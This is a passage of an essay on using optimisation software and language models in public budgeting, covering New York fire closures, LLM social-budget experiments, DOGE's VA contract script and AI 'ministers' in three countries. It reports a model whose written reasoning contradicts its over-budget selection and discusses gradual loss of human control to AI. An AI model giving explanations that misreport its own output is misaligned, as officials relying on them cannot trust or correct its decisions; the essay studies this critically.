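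The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) explicitly adopts neither division for the full ten years, but the first two-year guidelines match the states' proposal for Arizona. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) reports that the state will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27 per cent of its total supply.

Arizona's water department had already called the ten-year limits unacceptable, objecting in part to the possible cut of 3 million acre-feet, according to the Water Resources Research Center's *Reclamation Releases Colorado River FEIS*. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, warned that the plan might lead to lawsuits. The flexibility also makes planning harder, although one stated purpose of the new rules was to make water supplies more predictable.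 A city deciding whether to build a desalination plant knows its cuts for only two years and, after that, only the limits.

### New York's fire stations

The Beijing software rated a service higher the closer it was to people's homes. New York City used a similar measure for its fire service in the 1970s, and people still argue about the consequences. In the late 1960s, when the number of fire alarms was rising fast, Mayor John Lindsay's administration helped set up the New York City-RAND Institute to apply RAND's mathematical methods to city services. Its analysts studied where the city needed fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck. They could not reliably calculate how many deaths or how much damage an extra company would prevent, so they measured how long companies took to reach a fire.

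Travel time depends largely on distance. In 1973 two of the analysts, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, published a simple rule for estimating it:

average distance = constant × √(area / number of available companies)

Suppose the constant is 0.6 and two districts each cover 16 square kilometres, a crowded one with 16 companies and a suburban one with 4. The nearest company is on average 600 metres away in the crowded district and 1,200 metres in the suburb. Closing one company adds about 20 metres to that average in the crowded district and 186 metres in the suburb. On this measure, the crowded district looks like the obvious place to save money.

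In 1972 the fire department used the institute's analysis to close six companies and move seven others. Many more closed during the city's fiscal crisis in the mid-1970s. Over the same years, fire and abandonment destroyed much of the South Bronx. Joe Flood, in *The Fires* (2010), reports that seven of the Bronx's census tracts lost more than 97 per cent of their buildings between 1970 and 1980.

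Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), argue that closing fire companies in poor, crowded neighbourhoods allowed small fires to grow and spread, which drove residents out. Flood largely agrees, and also objects that the models assumed companies were always in their stations and ready to leave, when in the busiest parts of the Bronx they often weren't.

Suppose ten of the crowded district's 16 companies are already out at fires. The average distance from the other six is 980 metres, and closing one of them raises it to 1,073 metres. If the district also has ten times as many alarms as the suburb, closing a company there adds about five times as much total travel as closing one in the suburb. The square-root rule accounts for this because it uses the number of available companies, but an analyst who enters the total number instead will get the wrong answer when many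 companies are out at fires.

The closures' contribution to the destruction is disputed. Fires were increasing before 1972, and owners were already abandoning buildings. In *Born in Flames* (2025), Bench Ansfield puts much more of the blame on landlords who had their buildings burned for the insurance money. Both explanations could be partly right, since a slow response would let deliberately set fires spread further. But the city closed fire companies in neighbourhoods that were already in decline, so closures and fires would have occurred in the same places even if the closures had done little harm.

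People also disagree about how much the models were to blame. City leaders decided how much to save, and an analyst could argue that choosing stations by travel time was then better than guessing. Flood also reports that officials spared some stations in politically powerful neighbourhoods. If so, the final list reflected political pressure as well as the formula, although the formula made the list look neutral.

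A city that has to close fire stations today could learn more by closing them in stages. It could then compare districts that had lost a fire company with similar districts that had lost none, measuring how far fires had spread by the time crews arrived, and reopen stations where the difference was large.

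## Using language models to advise on spending

Optimisers and planning models need numbers, but much of what a finance ministry receives before a budget is prose. A bid for 40 million may run to 60 pages, with the costs in an annex and an overlap with another programme mentioned once in the middle. A language model can read it in seconds, put its purpose, cost and expected results in a table, and look for other bids that would pay for the same thing. It can also draft options, such as several ways to save 5 per cent of a transport budget, with an argument for each.

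Officials can check a summary or a table against the documents, but an answer about how to divide the money is much harder to check. When the health ministry used an optimisation program to divide 10 million, the objective was written down, so a minister could double the weight on rural patients and see the ambulance money triple. Suppose the minister asks a language model instead, and it suggests 5 million for vaccination, 3 million for screening and 2 million for ambulances, with a sensible paragraph about each. This answer contains no weight the minister can change. Any objective implicit in it comes from patterns the model learned in training and from the wording of the prompt.

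Analysts can still work out which weights an answer implies, but the next answer may imply different ones. On their square-root estimates, this division would be best for someone who valued a year of healthy life gained through ambulances 1.9 times as much as one gained through vaccination. If the minister asks the model again and gets 4, 3 and 3 million, the figure rises to 2.6, although nobody has changed their mind about rural patients.

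### Four models and two social budgets

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, April 2026) describes an experiment in which four commercial models divided a national social budget. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, from China's DeepSeek. The prompt gave each model $390 billion for Spain or $1.2 trillion for Germany to divide among 72 categories in 12 areas of spending, and described the country's problems. Spain's included youth unemployment of about 28 per cent, a housing crisis and an ageing population. Germany's included integrating more than two million refugees and housing shortages in large cities. The researchers ran each model six times for each country, producing 48 budgets.

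On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3 per cent of the Spanish budget and 14.1 per cent of the German one. The share is 40 to 45 per cent in the researchers' reference budget, an approximation based on OECD and European statistics. Housing received 8.7 per cent in Spain and 8.2 per cent in Germany, compared with about 2 per cent in the reference budget. The models also gave employment about twice its reference share, and health about a third less than its reference share.

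The models proposed very different budgets. Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the Spanish budget, DeepSeek 16.4 per cent and GPT-4o 7.9 per cent. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o is $69 billion, so a ministry that chose a supplier on price could get a much larger or smaller pension proposal without realising it. The supplier's country was a poor guide to a model's budget, because the two most similar budgets came from Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one.

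Some models also gave very different answers to the same prompt. The share DeepSeek gave to health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 per cent, or from $27 billion to $94 billion. The share Claude gave to pensions stayed between 24 and 26 per cent in Spain but ranged from 15 to 26 per cent in Germany. An official who has seen a model answer one question consistently can't assume it will do so for the next.

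Only Claude changed its budget much between the two countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each divided the two budgets almost identically.

### How far the pension gap can be trusted

The comparison with actual spending is less reliable than these differences between models and runs. Spain's $390 billion was about 26 per cent of its GDP, roughly what the country spends on social protection. But under the prompt, the same money also had to cover education, justice and the environment, which have no share in the reference budget, so less was left for pensions.

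A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that appear in both budgets. These make up about 60 per cent of the models' budget and about 86 per cent of the reference budget. The table uses the midpoints of the reference ranges, and the models' figures for pensions and housing are for Spain.

| Area | Models, share of whole budget | Reference, share of whole budget | Models, share of the five areas | Reference, share of the five areas |
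|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Children and family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

On this basis, the models give pensions about half their actual share instead of about a third, and the gaps for health and family nearly disappear. Housing rises from about four times its actual share to about six times. The tilt toward housing and jobs over pensions therefore remains after the correction, while the apparent underfunding of health and families mostly reflects what the prompt included.

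Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models learned this preference from public debate, where housing and youth unemployment come up more often than pensions. That is plausible, but the prompt also listed a housing crisis and high youth unemployment among Spain's problems. The researchers did not vary the prompt, so they can't separate its effect from that of training. The nearly identical budgets from GPT-4o and DeepSeek suggest that the descriptions had little effect on those two models, though both descriptions mentioned housing.

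The way the list divided spending into categories may also have affected the shares. It had seven categories for housing and five for pensions, so dividing the money equally among all 72 would have given housing 9.7 per cent and pensions 6.9 per cent. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent, which is close to that equal split. An official can test for this effect by merging the housing categories into one, splitting pensions into ten, and running the prompt again. If the shares change a lot, the choice of categories is influencing the recommended budget.

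The study's statistical tests also have a problem. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results and checks whether some groups rank consistently higher than others. With 24 independent runs for each country, its statistic, H, can't exceed 23, but the paper reports 49.5 for justice in Spain. The researchers seem to have counted each category within an area as a separate observation. The categories in one budget come from the same answer and compete for the same money, so the test overstates the evidence. The pension gap between Claude and GPT-4o in Spain doesn't depend on this test, because GPT-4o's six results vary too little for any of them to have come near Claude's lowest.

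Even a perfect comparison would not show that the actual budget is right. Pensions take a large share partly because governments made promises to workers decades ago. A citizen might reasonably want more money to go to housing, but Spain couldn't cut pensions by almost two-thirds next year without breaking those promises. The researchers list adding budget constraints to the prompt as future work, so their results don't show whether the models would have respected such commitments.

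Newer models have replaced all four, and the newer models' percentages may be quite different. A ministry could repeat the whole experiment on its own model with a few dozen prompts. This would be worth doing before officials see any of the model's answers, because experiments that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite found that a biased model can shift how people divide a budget.

### Choosing among residents' projects

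A model's answer is easier to judge when the goal is fixed in advance. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on local projects and the city funds a selection within a set budget. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, asked language models to choose the projects that would satisfy the most votes. They compared the results with a simple algorithm that keeps funding the project with the most votes per dollar, as long as it fits the remaining budget. The algorithm would fund a $20,000 playground with 40 votes before a $100,000 library with 60.

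The researchers used 24 sets of votes collected online, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. They tested three open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen 2.5) with three prompts. They instructed the models to follow the algorithm exactly, to treat the task as an optimisation problem, or to draw up five small selections and build the final one from them. They also varied the information about voters. The table shows averages across all models and prompts.

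| Information about voters | Benefit to voters, compared with the algorithm | Answers in the right format and within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 67% | 80% |
| Votes described in words | 70% | 75% |
| No votes, only details such as age, sex and education | 68% | 72% |

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When votes were given as numbers, Qwen achieved 59 per cent of the algorithm's result if told to follow the algorithm exactly and 90 per cent if told to optimise, although both prompts described almost the same calculation.

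The models' written reasoning did not always match their choices. In one case, Llama selected five projects costing about $816,000 on a budget of $500,000. Its explanation described the overrun and reduced the list to three projects, but the final selection still contained all five. In another case, it stopped after spending $137,000 because the next project supposedly didn't fit, although $363,000 was left. An official who read only the explanation in the first case would have approved the selection without noticing that it exceeded the budget.

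Damle and Faltings also found it promising that the models did about as well without votes as with them. They suggest that the models can infer what people want from details such as age and education, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested it by comparing the projects that the models expected to be popular with the top three-quarters by actual votes, and found an overlap of 49 to 73 per cent. Picking three-quarters of the projects at random would give an overlap of about 75 per cent on average. The models may instead have done well by choosing cheap projects, which is a good strategy under a tight budget regardless of what voters want. Replacing votes with guesses, even accurate ones, would also defeat the purpose of asking residents to vote.

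All three models date from 2024. Current models can write and run a short program to do the calculation, so arithmetic mistakes should now be much rarer. But a city that already has the votes can run the algorithm itself, which takes very little computing power and produces the same result every time. A language model could be more useful for turning residents' written comments into votes that the algorithm can count. Damle and Faltings's results are encouraging, although another language model wrote the comments they used, based on the original votes, and real comments would be messier.

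### Marking veterans' contracts for cancellation

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, had joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He started work on the VA review on 17 March, and within two days he had written a script that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts the script had flagged.

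The script showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. It asked first for details such as the contract's value, then whether the contract was "munchable". The model reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who added up the reported values would have got $37 billion, which should have alerted them to the error. The correct values were already in a public database.

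The model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they included little information about what a hospital needs to provide that care. ProPublica found that the model flagged internet services because they were several steps removed from patients. It also flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had found none of the requested details for the lift contract and treated it as administrative support.

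More than 500 contracts were on the list because the model classified their work as something VA staff could do. VA had a hiring freeze at the time and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs. Giving the model more of each contract would not have corrected this mistake, because the contracts don't include how many staff the department will have next year.

ProPublica also found that whenever Lavingia and his colleagues clarified the instructions in response to an error, the error was a contract the model had failed to flag, never one it had flagged wrongly. These changes made the script more likely to flag contracts, without anyone having to state how many useful contracts VA was willing to lose for each wasteful one it cancelled. But Lavingia published the code, which allowed outsiders to find these problems.

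Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend following his code's output, and that no contract ended without human review. He passed the list to VA employees with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and said the employees later corrected the wrong values. In *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), a VA spokesman described a "deliberative, multi-level review" by the staff responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. But many employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

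It is unclear how many cancellations the script caused. VA had announced 585 cancellations on 5 March, nearly two weeks before Lavingia wrote the script (Department of Veterans Affairs, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*, 2025). By June, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the script's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Officials may have chosen some of these for other reasons.

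VA's inspector general reviewed the wider effort and reported in September 2026 that VA had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion, according to a blog's summary of the findings (Bureaucracy Times, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million*, 2026). The department had initially reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, 2026). One contract that VA had valued at more than $21 billion was worth $74 million. The inspector general blamed a faulty dashboard and officials who didn't understand contracting terms, so errors even larger than the script's occurred without a language model.

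Officials were already short of time to review contracts before the script existed. On 21 February, they received 1,049 contract actions to review and report on in less than 11 hours, or about one every 38 seconds across the department. Some offices didn't finish, and one director told the inspector general that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. VA had a questionnaire for judging whether a contract mattered to veterans, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly.

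The inspector general nevertheless found that VA had generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). This finding is consistent with the evidence of haste, because those rules govern how the government ends a contract, and an official can follow them without having had time to learn what the contract is for.

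### Screening humanities grants

DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, museums and other cultural work. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. CBS News, citing the court's decision, reported that DOGE staff acknowledged they had not examined any of the applications. According to *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a summary by the law firm Feldesman, they used AI tools to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from terms such as "history", "culture" and "identity". Those words could describe almost any humanities project, so screening for them does little to distinguish one grant from another.

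The endowment's own officials had little say. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that sued on behalf of the people who had lost grants, quotes an email to DOGE acknowledging that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding a project. Two of the defendants, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for both DOGE and the General Services Administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026).

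On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful. She found that DOGE, rather than anyone at the endowment, had carried them out and had no legal authority to do so. She also found that the terminations violated the First Amendment by discriminating against grants for their viewpoint, and that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The judge criticised the use of ChatGPT, but the terminations would have been unlawful even if the model had identified every DEI-related grant correctly, because DOGE lacked the power to cancel them and the government was punishing a viewpoint. At Veterans Affairs, by contrast, the department had the power to end its contracts, and the main concern was whether it had chosen the right ones.

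The ruling came 13 months after the grants ended. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the judge ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. A museum that had cancelled an exhibition or let a researcher go in April 2025 still had no date for payment.

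## Choosing how much of the decision to hand over

An official who has an hour to approve one list of contracts to cancel has less control over the decision than an official who has a month to choose among three lists, although legally both make the decision. A government can choose in advance how much control officials will have over each task.

Suppose a health minister has money for seven clinics, and 20 towns want one. The table shows six ways she could use a system that analyses the sites.

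| Degree of delegation | What the minister receives | What she still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Travel times and patient numbers for all 20 towns | The goal, the options and the choice |
| Ranked options | Three plans, in order of merit | The choice among them, and whether to ask for others |
| One recommendation | A single plan naming seven towns | Whether to accept it, change it or start again |
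| Default | The same plan, which takes effect on 1 March unless she stops it | Whether to step in before that date |
| Vote | The decision of a committee on which the system has one vote | Her own vote, and the committee's rules if she sets them |
| Full decision | News of where building has started | The system's rules, and whether to switch it off |

Even when the system provides only information, someone has chosen what to measure. A ranked list of options limits the minister's choice more than it seems to. If she has to pick seven towns out of 20, there are 77,520 possible plans, and a list of three leaves out nearly all of them. She keeps more control if she can ask for the best plan that includes a particular town. If the system gives a single recommendation, she can still reject it, but she then needs another plan, and her staff may not have time to prepare one.

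A default takes effect unless the minister stops it. If she ignores a default to open seven clinics, they open, whereas none would open if she ignored a recommendation. Suppose her office receives 300 defaults a month, each takes 20 minutes to read, and her staff have 40 hours a month to read them. They can read 120, and the other 180 take effect unread.

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a well-known ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At one level, the machine acts unless its operator vetoes the action in time. The scale has no level for a vote because it covers one operator working with one machine. On a committee, the power of a vote depends on how the other members divide, so a system with one vote in eight may have less influence than one whose defaults take effect without anyone reading them.

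### Three governments on the scale

The United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Albania have each announced a formal role for an AI system near the top of government. In each case, the government announced a larger role than it has documented in practice.

| Country | Announced role | Documented practice | Who can overrule the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | One recommendation on each cabinet subject | The cabinet approved the system, but the announcements give no example of its advice | The cabinet |
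| Kazakhstan | A vote on the board of the state fund | Attendance at board meetings and a report of purchasing figures | The other directors, and the government as owner |
| Albania | Full decision on public tenders, in stages | Help for citizens using online services | The prime minister, and the officials who award tenders |

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reports that the system would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

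On 2 September 2026, the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal. The technology site tbreak (2026), drawing on official statements and press reports, adds that the system links each subject to past cabinet decisions and presents final recommendations based on approved sources. Whoever approves those sources therefore has some influence over the advice. If all 32 advisers run on the same underlying model, their agreement is little more evidence than one adviser's opinion.

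Ministers in the UAE can reject an AI system's advice. A new federal decree-law lets AI systems make recommendations but bars them from exercising discretionary powers (Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). The cabinet also receives recommendations from a council of ministers, formerly the Ministerial Development Council, but these may not be an independent second opinion because the council was due to get the same AI adviser as the cabinet.

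The government plans to delegate more below cabinet level. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* describes a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (software that carries out tasks by itself) within two years. The stated purpose is "more autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers could therefore still make every cabinet decision but lose much of their control over how departments carry those decisions out.

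Samruk-Kazyna is a state fund that owns much of Kazakhstan's oil, uranium, railway and electricity industries. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with voting rights. SKAI analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008.

At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, to 721 billion tenge. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) does not mention a vote by SKAI. It also lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which would mean fewer contracts than producers. This may be a typing error in the press release, but a director who relied on the comparison would need to check it.

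SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in September 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board met in person only five times that year and held its other 16 meetings by absentee ballot, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. The attendance table does not show how anyone voted. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025) asks who signs SKAI's ballots and notes that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors.

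At the end of 2025 the board had seven human members and SKAI. It decides by simple majority, so a proposal needs five votes if all eight vote. If four of the people support a proposal, SKAI's vote either passes it or leaves a tie. If only three do, SKAI can create a tie but cannot pass the proposal. However, if the rules let the chairman break ties, the chairman, two other directors and SKAI could pass a proposal that the other four people opposed.

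Kazakhstan's prime minister chairs the board, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* explains that the government, as sole shareholder, chooses the board's members. The government can therefore remove SKAI, just as it could already replace a human director who opposed it. SKAI's vote probably adds little to the government's power, but it could make the government's decisions look more independent than they are. The fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, although its later report counts only four independent directors, all human.

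According to the government's account of SKAI's first meeting, SKAI's analysis significantly reduces the influence of human factors. In November 2026, investigators detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. President Tokayev then ordered an overhaul of the fund, calling it "a center of corporate bureaucracy" (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). Smolina's report does not connect the suspected offence to any decision in which SKAI took part, so the detention is weak evidence about SKAI either way.

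Of the cases here, Albania's involves the most delegation announced and is the least documented. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's online portal, as a minister for public procurement. Under the plan reported by Brussels Signal (2025), ministries would gradually give up responsibility for choosing the winners of tenders, and tenders would become "100 per cent free of corruption". Before the announcement, Diella had helped issue 36,600 digital documents.

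The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet did not mention Diella. Article 2 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which has no legal existence of its own, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fourteen months after the first announcement, Rama said at a presentation that the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage, and people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a report of the presentation by the government's Media and Information Agency. Albania's stated plans have therefore moved from handing Diella the whole decision back towards using it for advice.

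### The case for handing over more

People also make mistakes. Officials get tired, misjudge probabilities and give undue weight to whatever they saw last, and committees can talk themselves into bad ideas. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that governments should compare a machine with the human process it would replace, because any machine looks bad next to a perfect decision-maker.

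Doctors who could overrule a biased health program corrected little of its bias. Officials at Veterans Affairs greatly overvalued a contract, a mistake that did not come from a language model. In New York, officials reportedly spared fire stations in politically powerful neighbourhoods. A fixed scoring rule would at least have treated those neighbourhoods like the others.

Speed also matters when delay does harm. A flood-relief payment that arrives in two days may be worth more to a family than a slightly better-judged one that arrives in two months. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) quotes the UAE's prime minister as promising "faster and more accurate decisions". Officials can measure speed, but they have no agreed measure of accuracy for most cabinet decisions.

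Because a system applies the same rules to every bid, its mistakes can fall mostly on one group, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose ten officials each assess 100 bids for a repair grant and each wrongly rejects eight. They make 80 mistakes, spread among many kinds of bidder. A system that assesses all 1,000 bids might wrongly reject only 50, but if all 50 came from rural councils that used an old form, a single region could lose most of its grants. A shared mistake is also easier to correct, since one change to the software would fix all 50. Delegation therefore works better when someone looks for patterns in the rejections and can reopen the cases.

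The argument from favouritism is plausible, but Albania's figures suggest that a government can make a lot of progress without delegating the choice. Rama said that procedures without competition fell from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. This fall came before Diella had any documented role in choosing winners. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts still attracted only one bid, and better scoring can't create competition for those contracts.

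Diella might help more with the paperwork. The planned system would collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so a small firm would no longer have to gather them itself. If that brings in more bidders, it will reduce opportunities for favouritism while officials still pick the winner.

Delegation can also move corruption to the people who control the software. An official who favours a friend's company can rig only the tenders they handle, but someone who can change the software's scoring rule can rig every tender it scores. Nicolas Kayser-Bril warns of this kind of corruption on a new scale in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch. In Albania, the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a report relayed by 24 Orë's *OCCRP*.

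### The case for keeping the choice with officials

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a public decision, however good its results, is legitimate only if people can understand how the government reached it and take part in the process. He worries that algocracy, his term for rule by algorithm, could undermine legitimacy by relying on systems too complex for people to follow.

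Suppose a system divides a road-safety budget in a way that would prevent 105 deaths, while the minister's own plan would prevent 100. Someone who cares only about outcomes should choose the system's plan. Someone who agrees with Danaher might choose the minister's plan, despite the five extra deaths, if nobody could explain to the people living on a dangerous road why the system gave it nothing. Five deaths is a lot to accept for that reason, and many people would refuse. The disagreement matters less when the system can show how it reached its plan, because the government can then adopt the better plan and explain it.

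Ministers' decisions can be opaque as well. A published formula may be easier to follow than a private deal between ministers, and citizens can consent to it in advance through their legislature. Congress, for example, votes on how to weight poor children in school grants. Danaher's objection is therefore weak against a short formula with published weights, but much stronger against a language model that divides the same money without written weights.

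Consent also depends on who the officials answer to. In a country where voters can remove the government, leaving a decision to ministers gives citizens some control over that decision. In the UAE, the rulers appoint the ministers, so leaving decisions to ministers mainly keeps power with the rulers.

Someone also has to answer for a bad decision. In Global Finance's *AI Minister Albania*, Klodiana Beshku of the University of Tirana asked who would be accountable if Diella made a mistake. One expert in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* worried about the idea that "the machine is perfect, and we cannot go against its decisions anyway." The decree partly addresses these concerns by making Rama responsible. But a company that loses a tender needs to know what was wrong with its bid, and a prime minister who never saw the bid can only defend the system in general.

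Some choices depend on disputed values, such as how much weight to give rural patients in the health budget. Here, information and ranked options are useful because they show what the minister would give up by favouring each value. A single recommendation is riskier because it includes an answer to the disputed question, and the minister may not notice.

These arguments support handing over more of the decision for some tasks than for others. There is a good case for letting a system set the default or make the full decision when the legislature has already settled the values and officials can detect errors and reverse them easily. Paying an invoice that matches an order usually meets all three conditions. A yearly grant to 500 districts under a formula set by law comes close. Next year's payment can correct an error, though a district may have dismissed teachers by then. Closing a fire station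 meets none of the conditions, because residents disagree about what matters, nobody can observe the fires that the station would have stopped, and rebuilding a crew takes years.

### Losing influence while keeping the power to decide

An official may keep the right to decide but gradually lose the ability to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that governments and economies broadly serve people both because people steer them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because governments and companies need people's work and thinking. If AI replaces that work and thinking, the need for people disappears and their direct control weakens.

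Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen without any AI system seizing power. Employers would stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, which would make automation harder to avoid. Companies that kept slow human oversight would lose to competitors without it. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI would give it more influence over what they thought. They conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the designers would face the same pressures.

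The argument about dependence is fairly convincing when applied to a finance ministry. Suppose 40 analysts have 25 working days to review 200 bids, and one analyst needs five days to rework a bid properly. They can rework all 200. If the ministry buys a system and keeps only eight analysts, they can rework 40. The minister can still reject the system's advice on any bid, but has an independent analysis for only a fifth of them.

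The same thing could happen without any job losses. If other ministries use language models to write bids and submit 600 instead of 200, the original 40 analysts can rework only a third of them. The finance ministry then needs AI to read the bids. It could resist this by limiting the number of bids, if the cabinet supported the limit.

The loss of skill takes longer to show. Junior analysts learn by working through bids themselves, and a ministry that automates this work saves money at once. Ten years later, it may have no senior analysts who know what a bad bid looks like. The system's good performance in ordinary years would hide the loss until a shock unlike anything in its data, such as a pandemic, when the ministry would most need people who could do the work.

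States seem to face weaker competition than companies do. An inefficient company may go bankrupt, but no rival can take over a finance ministry's job. States compete for investment and prestige, and the UAE, Kazakhstan and Albania all presented their systems as signs of progress. But Albania got its headlines more than a year before it was ready to build the procurement system, so a state may gain more prestige from announcing that it will delegate decisions than from delegating them. States have a stronger reason to delegate where a faster rival can hurt them, as in defence.

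Retired people are also an important counterexample to the argument about taxes. They pay little tax on wages, but pensions still take a large share of social spending in Spain and Germany. Pensioners vote, and governments find it hard to break promises made to them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whose taxes the state still needs, and that no country has tested what happens when the state needs almost no one's taxes.

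*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters for the claim that AI could displace people from nearly every role, but it matters less for a finance ministry, because a system would only have to be good enough for the ministry to stop employing analysts.

Ministers have also always depended on advisers they couldn't fully check. A minister with a few hours for a 400-page budget relies on civil servants, and people accept this as part of elected government. Relying on a decision-support system is similar, but civil servants can disagree with each other, resign or testify to a legislature about what happened. A ministry that replaces 40 people with one system loses most of these checks unless it pays for substitutes.

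AI could even increase human influence over budgets. An opposition party with three researchers could use it to prepare a full alternative budget, which only a finance ministry could do before. The public website for the Colorado River gave outsiders a similar ability, but only because the government let them use its model.

Samruk-Kazyna wants up to 70 per cent of decisions across its companies to have AI support within two years, according to its *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. "Support" could mean that software summarised a document or that a manager copied the software's recommendation. Reaching the target would therefore show that AI had become common in the fund's companies, but not how much managers depended on it or whether they had lost influence.

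The share of recommendations that officials override is more informative, but only when compared with how often the system is wrong. Suppose ministers change 12 of every 100 recommendations in a system's first year and two of every 100 in its fourth. If outside reviewers find that the system's serious mistakes also fell from 12 per 100 to two, ministers are probably still catching them. If the reviewers still find 12, ministers have stopped noticing most of them. The reviewers have to assess a random sample without seeing the system's advice, because experiments show that advice can influence the people who check it.

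Other evidence for the argument would be a finance ministry that could no longer produce a budget when its system failed, or a legislature that proposed fewer changes each year because it could not estimate their cost. It would count against the argument if opposition parties produced rival budgets, or if ministries dropped a system and still finished their budgets on time. The low use of AI in policymaking so far is not evidence either way, because the argument is about what happens after governments come to depend on AI.

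A ministry could test how much it depends on the system by preparing one randomly chosen part of the budget without it each year. If its analysts needed three weeks in the first year and nine in the fifth, the ministry would know that it was losing the ability to do the work, and would still have people who could teach others to do it.

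## Checking who may lawfully decide

The law reserves many decisions for particular people, so a government can't freely choose how much of a decision to hand over to a model. If a town council's model recommends moving 5 million from libraries to roads, someone has to check who has the power to move the money before anyone debates whether the roads need it more.

### Rules older than AI

The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and most democracies have a similar rule. A council's vote on its annual budget likewise authorises its spending. Suppose this council's rules let the finance director move up to 250,000 between services, and a committee of leading councillors up to 1 million. Moving 5 million would then require a vote of the full council. If the finance director approved the transfer alone, it would be unlawful even if the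 model were right about the roads.

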